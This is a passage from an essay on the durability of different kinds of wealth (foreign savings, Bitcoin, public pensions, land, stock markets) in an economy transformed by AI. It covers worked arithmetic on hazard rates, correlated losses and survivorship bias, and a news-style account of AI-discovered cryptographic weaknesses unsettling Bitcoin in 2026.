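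Many private Russian investors who were not under sanctions also lost access to their foreign shares because they held them through a Russian depository that the EU sanctioned in June 2022. A few owners have had some success in court. For example, Belgium's Council of State annulled the Treasury's refusal to release the assets of one Russian bank, BCS, ruling that the authorities had delegated the decision unlawfully (Герцен, in *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов*).

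People who hold money abroad therefore keep their claim to it only as long as the host government allows. Labor-replacing AI could expose more people to this risk. If most of the income went to companies and data centers in a few countries, savers elsewhere would want to own part of them, and the governments of those countries could cut these savers off.

### Cryptocurrency

Thousands of computers keep identical copies of the ledger for Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency. The ledger links each coin to a public key, a number that other people may see. Whoever knows the matching private key can sign a transfer, and the computers accept it without requiring a name. An owner therefore needs no registrar, bank or court, but nobody can reverse a theft, because the computers can't distinguish a thief who has the key from the owner.

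States and criminals have both taken large amounts of cryptocurrency by gaining control of private keys or of the companies that hold them. In October 2025 US prosecutors filed to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, worth some $15 billion, that were already in government custody in a fraud case. Earlier that year hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. People who leave their coins with an exchange have a claim on the company, with fewer protections than customers of a US stockbroker.

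All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. In late 2026, AI gave new reason to doubt that assumption. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had described how the company's models weakened a proposed signature scheme, though no system in everyday use. On November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on two of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It called the method no practical threat but said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

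Two days later the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to those new standards faster, because AI companies had privately reported other weaknesses in cryptography now in use. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings "aren’t an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new standards. They have restricted access to the details and plan to finish moving their own systems to the standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended.

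The statement doesn't identify the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin's signatures use an elliptic curve, but Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, objected that it is not the one people were worried about. He has an interest in calming buyers, but a weakness in one curve need not extend to another, and nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack that steals bitcoin.

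Owners lost money anyway, as Bitcoin fell to about $40,900 on December 5, roughly half its price a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). A false rumor that OpenAI had proved ordinary computers as powerful as quantum ones added to the alarm, and the price kept falling after OpenAI denied it. Bitcoin had already been falling since its record in October 2025, and The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) also mentions difficult economic conditions, so encryption was not the only cause. But investors clearly distinguished between coins, since several tokens that traders considered safe from quantum computers rose sharply, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026).

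Banks and brokers use vulnerable cryptography too, but they can replace their keys on a manager's order and reverse a fraudulent transfer. Bitcoin's users have to agree on a change, and their last upgrade took three years. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast partly because of this. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an analyst who described Bitcoin's price as a bet on whether the upgrade will arrive before quantum computers do.

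Bitcoin has no registrar, but an upgrade would also force the people who write its rules to decide what happens to coins whose owners have died, lost their keys or not paid attention. If the old signatures stay valid, a thief may eventually take those coins. If the network stops accepting the old signatures, the coins are frozen, including those of living owners who were slow to move them.

Bitcoin is also vulnerable to a loss of demand. Its software limits the supply to 21 million coins, but anyone can copy the software and start another currency, so the limit supports Bitcoin's value only while people prefer Bitcoin. Alexander worries that advanced AI systems would invent a much better cryptocurrency and leave holders of the old ones with nothing, though he concedes that Bitcoin has outlasted many technically superior rivals. Its popularity among people may not be much help in predicting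 what AI systems would choose.

### Pensions, citizenship and basic income

Public benefits are many people's most valuable asset, even though people don't count them as possessions. The average retired American worker gets about $25,000 a year from Social Security, the public pension system. Twenty years of that income is worth about $370,000 today at a 3 percent discount rate, close to the price of a typical house. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no private wealth or owe more than they own, so public benefits are almost all they have.

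A thief can't steal a future pension, and its owner can't gamble it away or sell it in a panic. But a legislature can change it for everyone at once. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers have no property right in Social Security benefits, however long they have paid in. Some public pensions have stronger protection. Illinois's constitution forbids cutting the pensions of state employees, and in 2015 the state's highest court struck down a law that would have cut them.

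Labor-replacing AI would directly reduce Social Security's income, about nine-tenths of which comes from a tax on wages. The program's trustees already projected in 2025 that the retirement fund's reserves would run out in 2033, after which its income would cover only 77 percent of benefits. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to find another source of money or let benefits collapse too, and its choice would depend on whether retired voters still had power.

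Alaska offers the best evidence on how a basic income might fare. Since 1982 it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016, after oil revenue slumped, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each recipient got $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans have still received a dividend every year, which suggests that a popular payment is hard to abolish, even though the governor was able to halve this one by veto.

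New claimants can also dilute a basic income. Alexander points out that if technology let people have any number of children, somebody would have to limit how many of them could receive payments.

Citizenship entitles people to most of these benefits, and it could become more valuable. Poor countries have been catching up partly because imported equipment made their cheap labor more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up, leaving each country's income per person roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Citizenship in a rich country might then be worth more than any savings a person could build up elsewhere.

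But governments can revoke individuals' citizenship. Kuwait, which depends on oil revenue and gives its citizens generous benefits, has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. A state that shares out income from AI would also be tempted to reduce the number of people it pays.

People who receive a basic income could become less dependent on it by saving. At a 30 percent yearly return, someone who saved $5,000 a year would have about $213,000 after ten years.

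### The holdings side by side

If AI ended most paid work and economic growth accelerated sharply, skills, long-term bonds and pensions funded from wages could all lose value in the same few years. Land and shares might gain value, but would then become targets for taxation. The table includes AI company shares and skills for comparison.

| Holding | What it depends on | Who could take it or reduce its value | What labor-replacing AI probably changes | Evidence |
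|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Register, police, tax rate | Conquerors, revolutionaries, legislators | Raises demand for sites with power and sun, and the temptation to tax them | Centuries of seizures, mixed record on price |
| House, without the land | Upkeep and people wanting to live there | Time, mainly | Makes new buildings cheaper, while the shelter stays useful | Good on aging, little on the effect of AI |
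| Data centers and chips | Power, parts, new chips | Armies, the host government, better chips | Raises income at first and may speed up aging | Strikes in 2026, disputed chip lifetimes |
| Bank money and short-term bonds | Issuer and stable prices | Governments, through inflation, default or a freeze | Raises the interest savers can earn | Long record of inflation and default |
| Long-term bonds | The same, for decades | The same, and higher interest rates | Lowers their price if people expect fast growth | Sound theory and data from ordinary growth rates |
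| Reserves and savings abroad | The host government's goodwill | The host government | Gives more people reason to hold them | Russia since 2022 |
| Cryptocurrency | Secret keys, sound mathematics, demand | Thieves, states with the keys, its own rule-makers | Finds weaknesses faster and may produce better rivals | Large thefts and the 2026 price fall, but no public break |
| Public benefits | Legislature, tax base, citizenship | Legislators and officials | Removes wage taxes but could make benefits easier to afford | Court rulings, Alaska's cut, Kuwait's revocations |
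| AI company shares | The company, its charter, the state | Insiders, regulators, legislators | Could multiply profits and the political interest in them | New share structures and an untested bill |
| Skills | Employers or customers who will pay | Nobody can seize them, but a state can ban their use | Cuts what most of them earn | Strong for past upheavals, which left demand for skill intact |

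## How to put numbers on durability and where they mislead

Once an owner knows what threatens a holding and who might protect it, the remaining step is to estimate how likely the holding is to last. The estimate will be rough, but a number is easier to check than a phrase like "fairly safe", which one person might use for a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 years and another for a 60 percent chance.

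### From one year to fifty

If the hazard rate, the yearly chance of loss, is 1 percent, an owner has a 99 percent chance of keeping a holding for one year and 99 percent of that, or about 98 percent, of keeping it for two. If the yearly hazard h stays constant, the chance of keeping the holding for T years is:

Chance of keeping it = (1 − h)ᵀ

| Yearly hazard | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
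|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Over ten years, a 0.5 percent annual risk of losing property looks much like a 2 percent risk. Over a century, the owner's chance of still having the property is better than even at 0.5 percent but only about one in eight at 2 percent.

When the hazard changes over time, the chance of keeping a holding is the product of the chances of keeping it through each period. Suppose an owner expects a hazard of 5 percent a year for a dangerous decade, then 0.5 percent a year for 40 calmer years. The owner has a 60 percent chance of keeping the holding through the decade and an 82 percent chance of keeping it through the calmer years, so the chance of keeping it for all 50 years is about 49 percent. Putting the calm years first gives the same answer for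 year 50, but the chance of still having the holding after ten years rises from 60 to 95 percent, and the owner has more time to move it somewhere safer.

Owners seldom know the hazard, and averaging their guesses about it understates their chance of keeping the holding. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 3.5 percent a year for the whole 50 years. The average rate of 2 percent implies a 36 percent chance of keeping the holding. But the two possible rates imply chances of 78 percent and 17 percent, which average 47 percent.

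### What a risk of loss does to returns

Let r be the return in a year without a loss, and L the fraction of the holding that the owner loses if the event happens. Then:

Expected return = (1 + r)(1 − hL) − 1

With a 5 percent annual return and a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, the expected annual return is 3.95 percent. After 50 years, an owner who started with $100 has either about $1,147 or nothing. The average is $694, but no single owner ends up with that amount. The average is a fair guide for a fund with many separate holdings, but a family with one farm needs to know the chance of ending up with nothing.

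Compensation reduces L, but late compensation reduces it by less than the payment's face value. China's settlement with American owners paid 41 cents on the dollar, about thirty years late. At a 5 percent discount rate, those 41 cents were worth about 9 cents at the time of the loss, so L was closer to 91 percent than to 59 percent.

### Keeping the holding but losing the share

The same holding, with its 5 percent return and 1 percent hazard, has a 61 percent chance of still belonging to its owner after 50 years, however fast everyone else's wealth grows. But the owner's share of total wealth does depend on that growth.

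| If total wealth grows by | Share after 50 years, if the owner keeps the holding | Chance of having at least half the original share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2.6 times the original | 61% |
| 10% a year | About a tenth of the original | 0% |

In the faster economy, the owner's share shrinks by about 4.5 percent a year and halves within 15 years. Slow growth in the owner's wealth therefore reduces the share more than four times as much as the risk of seizure does. The same arithmetic applies to the steady loss of wealth to newcomers.

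An owner's aim also affects how much risk makes sense. Trammell and Patel write that people who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth, and who aren't already among the richest, would have to take unusually large risks and will probably go bust. Someone saving for food and medicine in old age has no reason to take those risks.

### Why two holdings can fail together

Suppose an owner has two holdings, each with a 20 percent chance of loss over some period. The chance of losing both is 4 percent if the risks are independent and 20 percent if a single event causes every loss. In the middle row of the table, one event has a 10 percent chance of taking both holdings, and separate risks account for the rest of each holding's 20 percent.

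| How the risks are related | Owner loses both | Owner loses one | Owner keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Partly from one event | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| Entirely from one event | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Adding more holdings does little to protect against the shared event, which would wipe out all of them at once. The chance of losing all of ten independent holdings is about one in ten million, but a 10 percent chance of the shared event keeps the chance of losing everything at 10 percent or higher, however many holdings there are.

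Stock markets in the Second World War show how wrong it can be to assume that property rights fail independently in different countries. *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (Białkowski and Ronn, 2014) lists thirteen occasions between 1921 and 1996 when a country with a stock market lost basic civil and property rights. Eleven of them fell between April 1938 and July 1944. Within eleven weeks in 1940, German forces invaded Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium and defeated France, so an investor who had spread money across those five countries would have had all of it under occupation.

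The data cover roughly 2,400 country-years (one country for one year), which makes the average hazard about 0.55 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of five independent markets all failing in the same year is about five in a trillion. But the hazard was close to the average in almost no year. It was about 7 percent from 1938 to 1944 and below 0.1 percent in the rest of the period.

Diversification still helps against smaller shocks. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton) reports that stocks and bonds have each lost more than 70 percent of their real value several times since 1900, while a mix of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds has never lost more than half. It also reports that stocks and bonds now move together more than they used to, and that the US stock market is more concentrated in a few companies than at any time in at least a century.

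When an estimate puts the chance of total loss implausibly low, someone has usually multiplied the probabilities of risks that are not independent. An owner can look for a common cause by listing what would ruin each holding and checking whether any event appears more than once. For example, a programmer's house near the office, shares in the employer and pension funded by wage taxes may all be exposed to the same risk. Trammell and Patel suggest favoring capital that can move if a shock or tax might hit the country where it is located, which helps with local causes but not with worldwide ones.

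### Markets that drop out of the record

Most long-run estimates of what shares earn come from the United States, which had no invasion, revolution or long market closure in the 20th century. These estimates are therefore prone to survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that came through it. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share prices for 39 markets, including ones that had closed. From 1921 to 1996, US share prices rose 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Leaving out dividends, $100 would grow over 75 years to about $2,350 at the US rate and about $180 at the median rate.

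Even these figures are uncertain. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), an earlier draft, put the rates at about 5 percent and 1.5 percent, so the estimate for the typical country fell by almost half before publication.

Closed markets leave a gap in the data, and somebody has to decide what the shares were worth in the meantime. The NBER's 1997 summary of the draft compares three worldwide indexes for 1921 to 1995:

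- One counted each market only since its last interruption, and returned 5.35 percent a year.
- Another linked prices across temporary closures but left out the losses from permanent ones, and returned 4.86 percent.
- The last assumed that shares lost half their value when a market closed for good, and returned 4.74 percent.

Over 75 years, the seemingly small gap between the first and the last would lead an investor to overestimate the final value by more than half.

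The published version assumed a 75 percent loss when a market closed permanently and spread the change in price evenly over the gap when it closed temporarily. Białkowski and Ronn consider these assumptions much too generous. They argue that money has no real purchasing power for someone without basic rights, so they set a market's value to zero when those rights ended and restored it only after the rights returned.

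| Treatment of interrupted markets | $1 invested worldwide in 1921, by 1996 | The same, without the US |
|---|---|---|
| Jorion and Goetzmann's method | $155 | $102 |
| Total loss at each interruption | $108 | $47 |

These amounts are in dollars before inflation. Białkowski and Ronn accept that assuming a total loss gives an upper limit, which is clearly too high for many owners. Many French factory owners kept their plants during the occupation, while officials confiscated Jewish families' businesses, so one figure for the whole French market is wrong for both groups. Owners also fared differently in Russia in 2022. The trade publication Investment Officer counts it as a total market loss, along with Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, but Russians were soon trading again in 2022 while foreign investors could not sell.

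A better sample also raises the estimated risk of loss for ordinary savers. *Stocks for the Long Run?* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) uses about 2,700 country-years of returns from 39 developed countries, and includes each country only from the time when investors could have recognized it as developed. In 30-year histories simulated from these data, an investor in one country's shares had a 12.1 percent chance of losing money after inflation, compared with 1.2 percent when the simulations used US data alone. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the investor ended with 47 cents or less for each dollar invested. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21 percent after inflation over the next 30 years.

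A long record with no gaps is suspect because someone at the start might not have been able to pick the countries it covers. In 1900, the world's stock market value was spread fairly evenly among countries, and nobody could have known that the US would hold about 62 percent of it by 2026.

Market prices are not a reliable substitute for this history, because investors can badly misjudge the danger. British shares fell 55 percent from their peak and Swedish shares 36 percent during the war, though both countries stayed independent. Polish and French shares had fallen only about 23 percent from their early 1938 level when those countries collapsed. British and Swedish shares fell further partly because, by mid-1940, investors there had seen what defeat meant. Across the larger sample, markets that later closed for good fell 27 percent in the preceding year, compared with 16 percent for markets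 that recovered. That difference is too small for an owner to know which kind of market they are in.

### Which past to compare with

Past upheavals suggest very different hazards for an economy run by AI. The table converts several of these upheavals into yearly rates. The figure for oil and mines assumes that governments took 90 percent of them, because Stephen Kobrin gave no exact share.

| Comparison | What the rate measures | Rate per year |
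|---|---|---|
| Conquest: England, 1066–1086 | Existing owners' loss of landed income | About 12% |
| Oil: foreign-owned fields and mines, 1960–1976 | Loss to host governments | About 13% |
| Industrialization: England's richest 1 percent, 1892–1992 | Decline in their share of wealth | About 1.3% |
| Stock markets, 1921–1996 | Loss of basic rights in the country | About 0.55% |
| Economic disasters, 20th century | Large falls in output per person | 1.5–2% |
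| Economic crises since 1870 | Falls of 10% or more in output or consumption | About 3.5% |

The last two rows come from the economist Robert Barro and from *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa 2008). The rate in the second study is about twice as high, partly because it counts smaller falls. Neither study measures expropriation. The conquest of England would probably not appear in a list of such falls, because the land kept producing for its new owners.

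Even one comparison can support opposite conclusions. A foreign company with an oil field in Venezuela lost it, while a Norwegian with a house in Oslo lost nothing and gained a claim on a very large public fund. Industrialization is ambiguous too, because an industry can shrink to almost nothing as a share of the stock market and still reward its owners well. Railroads fell from 63 percent of the US stock market's value in 1900 to less than 1 percent today, yet Dimson and colleagues found that railroad shares have outperformed the US market over that period.

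The rates for England and for foreign oil companies also apply only to owners already caught in an upheaval. An owner elsewhere has to multiply by the chance that one happens. Suppose someone with an index fund in a stable democracy considers three possible futures over the next 20 years, with invented numbers:

| Future | How likely | Chance of keeping the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and parliament keep working, with a hazard of 0.2% a year | 80% | 96% |
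| Institutions weaken, with a hazard of 3% a year | 15% | 54% |
| A seizure on the scale of 1066 | 5% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an 85 percent chance of keeping the fund. Doubling the hazard in the first row lowers that chance only to 82 percent. Raising the probability of a mass seizure from 5 to 15 percent, with the extra 10 points taken from the first row, lowers it to 76 percent. The owner should therefore spend more time estimating how likely each future is than refining the hazard for quiet years, although history is least helpful in estimating those likelihoods.

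If replacing one plausible comparison with another changes the estimate severalfold, the honest result is a range, because the midpoint alone would hide the disagreement that matters most.

### When today's concepts may not apply

These estimates assume that future property will resemble present property closely enough for past rates to be informative. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to imagine that AI could have fantastic abilities and still be controlled by people and governed by property laws as understood in 2025. He considers a loss of human control more realistic. If AI instead produced abundance for everyone, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

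Others raise the same doubt about economic reasoning in general. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who has no idea whether taxing wealth or consumption would be better in a completely transformed world, because the assumptions behind the textbook answer might fail. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, points out that long-range forecasts build assumptions on other assumptions, and changing any of them can change the prediction. He finds such forecasts interesting but rarely enough to justify decisive action now.

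To put Krier's point in numbers, a forecast that needs five independent assumptions, each 80 percent likely, has only a 33 percent chance of being right. This applies equally to the prediction that property will become meaningless and the prediction that families will own galaxies. But if the assumptions all depend mainly on whether people can control AI, they could hold or fail together, and the forecast's chance of being right could be as high as 80 percent.

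The economist Brian Albrecht, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says he has no good intuition about galaxies in 1,000 years, so he thinks it reasonable to build from the basics. A more practical reply is that people have to decide anyway. An endowment that refuses to guess will still spend some fraction of its money this year, and that fraction makes sense only under some view of the future. Thompson, for example, writes in a footnote that he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art and working hard to build up capital for her.

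Many decisions need only a rough estimate of durability. Suppose a saver can spend $1,000 now or invest it at 5 percent after inflation for 20 years, when it would be worth $2,653. If a dollar is equally useful at both times, investing is better on average whenever the chance of still being able to use the money is above 38 percent, so the saver only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that. The threshold is higher for someone who expects to be so rich by then that more money would hardly matter, and lower for someone who expects to lose their income.

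This reply works well for the next ten or twenty years but poorly for the next thousand. Forecasters have probably gone too far when they assume a familiar institution will last after the reason for it is gone. For example, Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large inheritances, but Mowshowitz doubts there would be many to tax if medicine had stopped the very rich from dying.

### Whether a holding will last and whether it should

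A high durability estimate does not show that a holding is justified. In 1830 a British slaveholder with allies in Parliament had good reason to expect compensation if slavery ended, and it was paid, but the claim was indefensible. Conversely, the Cherokee had a strong claim to their land but a poor chance of keeping it.

People confuse whether wealth will be protected with whether it should be. Someone who regards a tax on AI companies as theft may be too confident that judges will strike it down, and someone who thinks large fortunes are unjust may be too confident that voters will break them up. One test is to repeat the estimate for the same asset, country and law, but with an owner one likes much less. If the estimate changes, a moral judgment is influencing it.

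According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies, even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that arrangement if it were stable. They could disagree about whether the arrangement is acceptable and still assign it the same probability.

Moral opinions belong in a forecast as facts about the people who hold them. If most voters come to think, rightly or wrongly, that nobody deserves a fortune earned by machines, the risk to large fortunes rises for as long as those voters can change the law.
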